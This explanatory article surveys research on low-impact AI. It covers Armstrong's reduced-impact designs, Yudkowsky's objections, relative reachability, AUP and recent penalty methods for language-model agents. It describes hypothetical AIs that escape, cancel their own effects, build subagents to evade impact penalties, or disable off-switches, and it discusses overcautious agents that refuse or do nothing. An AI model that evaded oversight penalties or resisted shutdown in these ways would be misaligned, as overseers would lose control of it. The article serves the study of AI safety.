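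*Goodman's new riddle of induction*, on the University of Notre Dame's website, explains why we can't reject "grue" because its definition has two cases. If "bleen" is the reverse of "grue", then "green" can also be defined with two cases, as grue if observed before now and bleen if not. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" just as artificial.

Armstrong argues in *Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds* (2015) that whether a category is natural depends on the evidence one expects to find. In his version of "grue", an object is green at some times and blue at others. On Earth, we can see that an emerald is green without looking at a clock, but we can't tell whether something is "currently grue" without also learning its colour and the time. He imagines a planet where several green suns are always visible and a large blue sun rises and sets. A diamond there would regularly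 change between green and blue, and people would find a word for such objects useful.

His next post, *Grue, Bleen, and natural categories* (2015), turns this into a formula. Let Z be a yes-or-no fact that an AI might use in its goals, and let E be the evidence it might find. For each possible piece of evidence, calculate the ratio

P(Y and Z|E) × P(¬Y and ¬Z|E) / [P(Y and ¬Z|E) × P(¬Y and Z|E)]

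This is the odds of Z if the other AI is on, divided by the odds of Z if it is off. Armstrong takes the logarithm of this ratio and calculates its variance over all possible evidence. A smaller variance means a more natural category.

Evidence about Z alone multiplies both odds by the same amount, and evidence about Y alone changes neither, so the ratio stays the same in both cases. The ratio changes only if the evidence connects Y and Z in a new way. Suppose, for example, that the chance of nuclear war doesn't depend on Y, and that the AI is about to read one of two equally likely news reports.

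| Report | Chance of war | Ratio for "war" | Ratio for "war if Y, peace if ¬Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 0.1 | 1 | 1/81 |
| Alarming | 0.9 | 1 | 81 |

For plain "war", the logarithm of the ratio is 0 after either report, so the variance is zero. For the artificial category, it is about −4.4 or +4.4, and the variance is about 19. The test allows Z and Y to be related. If the other AI tripled the odds of war whatever the evidence, "war" would still pass.

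Armstrong didn't expect the variance to be exactly zero in practice, because somebody will always write a sentence that mixes up the time and the colour of an object. He knew of no principled limit on the variance. He suggested instead that a category should not be a mixture that could be split into more natural parts, but he was unsure whether his definition captured this.

### Presidents and asteroids

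Armstrong returned to the laser in July 2015 with *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*. Each AI now designs the goals of a robot that will walk around, meet people and other robots, and then aim one coordinate of the laser. As before, the AI wants the correct coordinate and strongly prefers a low impact if the other AI is off. It must also write the robot's goals in terms of a set of variables, Z, that passes the variance test. The test uses a random sample of space at the moment both AIs come on. Armstrong defined the sampling as a theoretical process that the AI can't physically affect. He had warned that a powerful AI might make "bleen" a natural category by smashing clocks and putting up bleen detectors everywhere.

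A robot that is safe in most situations may still fail in rare ones, and a situation that is rare with the other AI off may be common with it on. Armstrong therefore limited how much the probabilities can change. For every combination of values of the variables, the ratio

P(Z|Y) / P(Z|¬Y)

has to be between 1/100 and 100. If the robot fails only for combinations that have a total chance of one in a million given ¬Y, their total chance given Y is at most one in 10,000.

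The AI could get around this limit by hiding a large change inside a vague variable. Suppose the robot has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the other robot if the other AI is on, and one chance in a million if it is off. The probability changes by a factor of 950,000, so "I see the other robot" can't be a variable. But if the chance of rain is 30 per cent, turning the other AI on raises the probability of "it rains or I see the other robot" only from 0.3 to 0.965. The chance that neither happens falls from 0.7 to 0.035, a factor of 20, so the combined variable is within the limit. Armstrong ruled out such combinations by requiring that no variable can be split into natural parts that change more than the whole.

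With these rules, the robots should aim correctly. Each robot's goals are to aim its own coordinate correctly and otherwise do little, assuming the other AI is off. The other AI is actually on, so the robot soon meets the other robot, but its goals can't take this into account and it carries on as before. The asteroid was not certain to hit the Earth, and the laser isn't perfect. Armstrong assumed that good aim makes a collision about ten times less likely, which is well within the limit of 100, so saving the planet should still count as low impact by the robot's measure.

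Commenters were not convinced. One pointed out that good aim has little impact only if the other robot is off, which a robot whose goals ignore Y can't assume. It should allow for the possibility that its aim will save the planet, so it might refuse to aim. Armstrong agreed that accuracy and low impact conflict when both robots are on. He said the design was an attempt to carry both over from the case where they don't conflict.

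Another commenter raised the subagent problem again. The robot's goal could be to build another AI with a fixed program that starts a nuclear war if Y is true. Whether the robot has built that AI doesn't depend on Y. Armstrong answered that this goal could be split into parts, because a later nuclear war would be evidence that the robot had built the AI if Y is true, but not if Y is false. The commenter replied that the same argument would rule out aiming the laser, because the asteroid's destruction is evidence of a correct y-coordinate only if the x-coordinate was also correct.

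Armstrong accepted this. "A laser destroys the asteroid" fails the test, but he thought "the asteroid hits the Earth" would pass, because its probability changes only tenfold, so the AI could use that variable instead. The design's safety then depended on the hundredfold limit, which is far too loose for nuclear war. If the chance of war was 0.5 per cent, the robots could raise it to 50 per cent within the limit.

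He then proposed lowering the limit to 2 and exempting the asteroid's deflection. If A is an announcement a week later that the asteroid missed, the ratio P(Z|Y,A) / P(Z|¬Y,A) has to be between 1/2 and 2. This is the same method as in the stock example. It would keep a 0.5 per cent chance of war below 1 per cent in futures where the asteroid misses. However, P(Z|Y) depends on what the robots do, and the AI has to choose the variables while it is still designing the robots. Armstrong didn't explain how the AI should calculate the ratio before it knows how they will behave.

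In the post, Armstrong described three ways the design could fail. The dangerous one is that the rules against splitting variables don't work. The robot's low impact might then not carry over to the case in which both AIs are on. Its behaviour would be undefined, and although it would have no particular incentive to do harm, no constraint would prevent it. In the two harmless failures, the AI might find no robot that satisfies all the rules and do nothing, or it might evade the attempt to increase its impact and remain an ordinary low-impact AI that achieves little. He wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound, and later added a note that the post was unclear and needed rewriting.

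Armstrong later worked on the general problem of extending concepts to new situations, which he called concept extrapolation, and he listed low-impact AI among the things that solving it would make possible. In a 2022 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that an AI should basically ignore "grue and bleen" extensions, in which a concept reverses for no apparent reason, unless there is evidence for the reversal. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked how a program would recognise them, for instance if a preference reversed once the Bitcoin blockchain reached a certain length. Armstrong suggested weighing several criteria, including simplicity and people's own views about how their preferences should behave, and testing whether this worked.

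## The incentive to cancel effects, and later impact measures

Yudkowsky raised the best-known objection to Armstrong's approach in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would use "massive-scale nanotech" to cancel its own butterfly effects (the large eventual results of tiny disturbances), forcing the world back onto the path it would have followed without the AI. He thought an AI told to minimise a huge penalty over the whole world would "exert lots and lots of power".

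Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong had thanked for help with the post, was also pessimistic about such schemes but thought this objection failed. He argued that the AI can always choose to do nothing, so if a task is worth at most 1, the penalty only needs to be reliably at least 1 for worldwide nanotech and small enough for some useful plan to keep a positive score.

Christiano also pointed out that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Yudkowsky had imagined someone asking an AI whether a computer program ever halts. The answer "yes" makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes, and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano replied that the sneeze would not change the probability of a hurricane, because countless other random events matter just as much. He suggested thinking of a hurricane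 as occurring if an odd number of a million small events happen.

In that model, the AI gives each small event i a probability pᵢ. Learning whether one event happened changes the probability of a hurricane by the product of |1 − 2pᵢ| over all the other events. If any of those other events has a probability of one half, the product is zero. Even if the AI is 99 per cent sure about each of a thousand other events, the product is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two billionths.

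A commenter called wedrifid replied with an example that doesn't involve chaos. Someone again asks the AI whether a program halts, but now the answer proves a theorem. The AI foresees that the theorem will lead to a discovery in applied physics and then to a new way of producing energy. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would reveal how important the answer is, so the AI takes drastic action to limit the change. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that one predictable effect was enough to make the point. Yudkowsky's own example would have been an answer that causes a researcher to break up with a partner, after which the AI goes to great lengths to reunite them.

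Christiano had a narrower design in mind. The AI writes its answer in a register, people destroy the rest of the machine after half an hour, and they read the answer after an hour. The penalty counts only what happens outside the box during that hour, so it ignores whatever people later do with the answer. Yudkowsky objected that the safety came from the short time limit, the short answer and the destroyed computer, not from measuring impact. Christiano agreed that his design was just a formal version of "stay in the box", and he doubted that Armstrong's more general aim was possible.

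The point about refusing to answer has a better reply. In this design, the baseline is a world where a random event replaces the AI's output with a blank. If the AI chooses to output a blank, people see the same thing and react the same way, so the penalty is about zero. Armstrong accepted that an AI able to foresee the effects of its answer would "simply do nothing".

Christiano's argument therefore works for unpredictable effects, but a useful answer often has predictable ones. What the AI does about them depends on whether the penalty also counts the act of cancelling them. Suppose an answer is worth 1 and its consequences carry a penalty of 3, so that answering scores −2 and staying silent scores 0. If the AI could answer and cancel the consequences for a total penalty of 0.4, it would score 0.6 and so would do both. If the machinery for cancelling them carried a penalty of more than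 1, it would stay silent. Armstrong's rule of counting the worst deviation at any moment was meant to make the penalty for cancelling large. Nobody in the discussion showed that a particular list of variables would achieve this.

### Cancelling the benefits

Yudkowsky returned to the problem four years later in *Low impact*. An AI that cures cancer with as little impact as possible might notice that the global death rate has fallen and take other actions to keep it constant. It might alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies on its expected course.

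He also doubted the defence that only foreseeable effects count. An AI might then be free to release poisons as long as it didn't know whom they would hurt. A variable for total deaths would catch this case, because the AI could predict the number of victims without knowing who they were, but somebody would have to include that variable.

Exempting the consequences of a successful task creates a different problem. If the task is to paint all cars pink, people should be free to notice that their cars are pink. But if the AI uses self-replicating pink nanomachines, their spread is also a consequence of the paint job. Yudkowsky considered allowing only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Most ways of painting a car let people see the colour without destroying the biosphere. But the rule fails for an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant, because we would want it to release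 less radioactivity than is typical. He suggested an impact measure might still be useful for listing a plan's largest side effects, so that people could decide which to allow.

### Choosing a baseline

Later researchers tested small versions of these problems in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure deviation from it. At each step, their agent receives

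r(s, a) − β · d(s_next; s′_next)

Here r is the task reward for taking action a in state s, and d is the deviation of the next state from the baseline state s′. The weight β corresponds to Armstrong's μ.

They credit Armstrong and Levinstein with defining inaction as the AI never being deployed. In their own experiments, they used a baseline in which the agent is present but does nothing. They then replaced it with a "stepwise" baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

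To measure deviation, they averaged the loss of access to every possible state:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(A(s′, x) − A(s, x), 0)

N is the number of states, and A(s, x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x. A is 1 if the agent is already at x, falls with the number of steps needed, and is 0 if x is out of reach. This penalty is called relative reachability. Suppose there are 100 states, all within reach from the baseline state, and A is 1 for every state within reach, regardless of distance. An action that puts 5 of them permanently out of reach has a penalty of 0.05, and one that puts 60 out of reach has a penalty of 0.6. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, would give both actions the maximum penalty of 1 if neither allowed a return.

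Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in grid worlds, which are tiny simulated environments made of squares. In the sushi test, a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent should leave it alone on its way to a goal. In the vase test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt and should not put it back. In the box test, it should take a slightly longer route to avoid pushing a box into a corner for good. The results for relative reachability, in the version where distance matters, were:

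| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase safe | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Agent never acts | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise | yes | yes | yes |

When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. When the baseline was the agent never acting, it rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back to be broken. This is a small-scale version of curing cancer and then restoring the death rate. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo the rescue because the penalty for rescuing the vase applies only once, and leaving the vase alone afterwards adds no further penalty.

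The new baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks only later, and by then the damage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulated what would follow if the agent did nothing after its last action, and compared this with what would follow if it had not taken that action either. Like Armstrong's proposal, this compares two futures, but they separate at the agent's latest action instead of at the switch, and the method does not use an ideal reasoner to look for evidence of the agent.

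The experiments show that the choice of baseline can cause or remove this kind of behaviour. However, the researchers had a perfect simulator, which Armstrong's designers would lack, and they chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of safe performance. The designers of a superintelligence could not safely choose a value this way.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Naiff and Goel add that some cancelling is desirable, such as closing a door after carrying in the groceries. They consider it more dangerous for an AI to reverse old changes, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. If the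 AI chooses a whole plan at once and compares it with inaction over the same period, the incentive to cancel returns within that period.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted, and combined it with a different measure of deviation. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

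Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides this sum by the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward. The idea is that many goals depend on the same things. For example, spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that protects its ability to pursue a variety of goals should therefore also protect what its designers wanted.

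The penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability as well as losses. If people are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grid worlds: versions of the box, vase and conveyor problems, one with a person the agent might bump into, and one with an off-switch. AUP behaved as intended in all five. Relative reachability with the never-acting baseline did so in three, and an agent with no penalty did so in two. AUP with the never-acting baseline failed only the vase test, and AUP with a penalty on losses alone failed only the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five as well if it used both their design choices.

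The version that passed every test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test because it underestimated delayed effects. The auxiliary goals were random and none described the side effects to avoid, but as few as five goals were enough to prevent them.

In these worlds, the weight λ had an upper limit of 1. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty was therefore also 1 and the total was 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished the task that way. Turner and colleagues suggested lowering λ until the agent became useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe for a powerful AI, but researchers can restart a grid world.

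In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in the much larger environments of SafeLife, a benchmark based on the Game of Life. They used a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, and their agents still completed tasks while avoiding many side effects.

AUP resembles an idea in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, which was to check that turning on the AI makes little difference to the expected value of any of a large set of utility functions. That check measures how good the future would be by each standard, whereas AUP measures how good the agent could make it. An AI that built a robot army it never intended to use might barely change the first quantity but would greatly change the second. Turner and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein for a different idea, minimising changes to features of the world, so their citation does not show that the check on many utility functions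 inspired AUP.

### Armstrong's criticisms of the later measures

In 2020 Armstrong argued that AIs could use subagents to evade measures like AUP, as they could in his own two-AI design of 2015. Naiff and Goel explain that AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself can do. An AI penalized for becoming more powerful could build a second machine that pursues the AI's goal without taking orders from it. The first AI's own abilities might then stay almost the same while the second machine took over. This works only if building the machine doesn't itself change those abilities much, but Naiff and Goel report that this restriction turned out to be loose. The AI might also persuade a person to act for it.

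The loophole does not work for every measure. Subagents do not directly defeat relative reachability, because its penalty for losing abilities still applies if a subagent takes those abilities away. But relative reachability allows the AI to gain power, and a powerful enough AI could change the world drastically while keeping every state within reach. Armstrong's older list of variables has an advantage because it measures the state of the world regardless of who changed it.

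Armstrong's other criticism was that nobody can judge impact without knowing something about human values. In a 2019 example, a robot could save time by knocking over a bucket of water. Refilling the bucket reverses the damage if any water will do, but not if somebody needed the original contents. The robot can't determine which is the case from the physics of the spill. Like his example of the planets' shifted orbits, this is evidence against a simple, value-free definition of low impact.

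Naiff and Goel accept that impact depends on values but argue that it should be easier to learn than values as a whole. An AI needs to judge impact accurately only for the mild actions it might take, and overestimating impact would make it less useful but not less safe. It can also use rough substitutes. The Moon's disappearance would count as a large impact even for people who don't care about the Moon, because so much else would change. People may also agree about impact when they disagree about values. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have said that invading Poland had a large impact.

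Where people disagree, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate anyone gives. This would be cautious, but in a large population somebody will object to almost anything, so the AI might again do nothing. The argument supports learning part of human values first, which is less than Armstrong originally hoped.

### Penalties for language-model agents

In March 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) described existing impact measures as limited to simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require an agent to observe the state of its environment. Some researchers continued to work on such measures. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) follows Krakovna and Turner in using the stepwise baseline, and penalises only negative effects. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP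 to agents that can only partly observe the world and must rely on beliefs about it. His design has five separate objectives, including low impact, deferring to people and preserving their access to the off-switch.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted AUP to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with overseers that score each possible action. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for a cautious baseline action. This avoids the main practical obstacle to using AUP outside small worlds, which is calculating what the agent could achieve for each goal.

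It also adjusts the weight of the penalty automatically:

λ_next = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm from the last action, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.15, a harmful action with ℓ = 1 raises λ by 0.085, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015.

Overman and Bayati tested this on text-based adventure games in which players can gain rewards by acting unethically. A stronger language model chose the actions, and five copies of a weaker one acted as overseers, each concerned with a different ethical question. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were:

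| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The looser target cut violations by about two-fifths without reducing reward, while the stricter one reduced reward by about a quarter. In a coding test, the method also kept a deliberately misaligned agent's rate of harmful changes close to the chosen targets.

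This works as a way to choose the weight, but only where mistakes can be tolerated, because λ rises after harm has occurred. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which were Armstrong's main concern. It also relies on human values from the start, since the baseline in the games was whichever available action had the fewest ethical violations. Overman and Bayati build directly on AUP and cite Armstrong and Levinstein only as related work.

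None of these recent methods appears to sample the future for evidence of the AI or to use a world where the AI was never switched on. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites Armstrong and Levinstein alongside Krakovna and Turner, and describes the field's usual baseline as one where the agent takes no action.

Other researchers penalise a specific harm. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another that can damage the work of an absent team. Penalising this damage reduced the share of harmful outcomes among the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. The penalty made the agents safer partly by making them less helpful, even though the harm was specified in advance.
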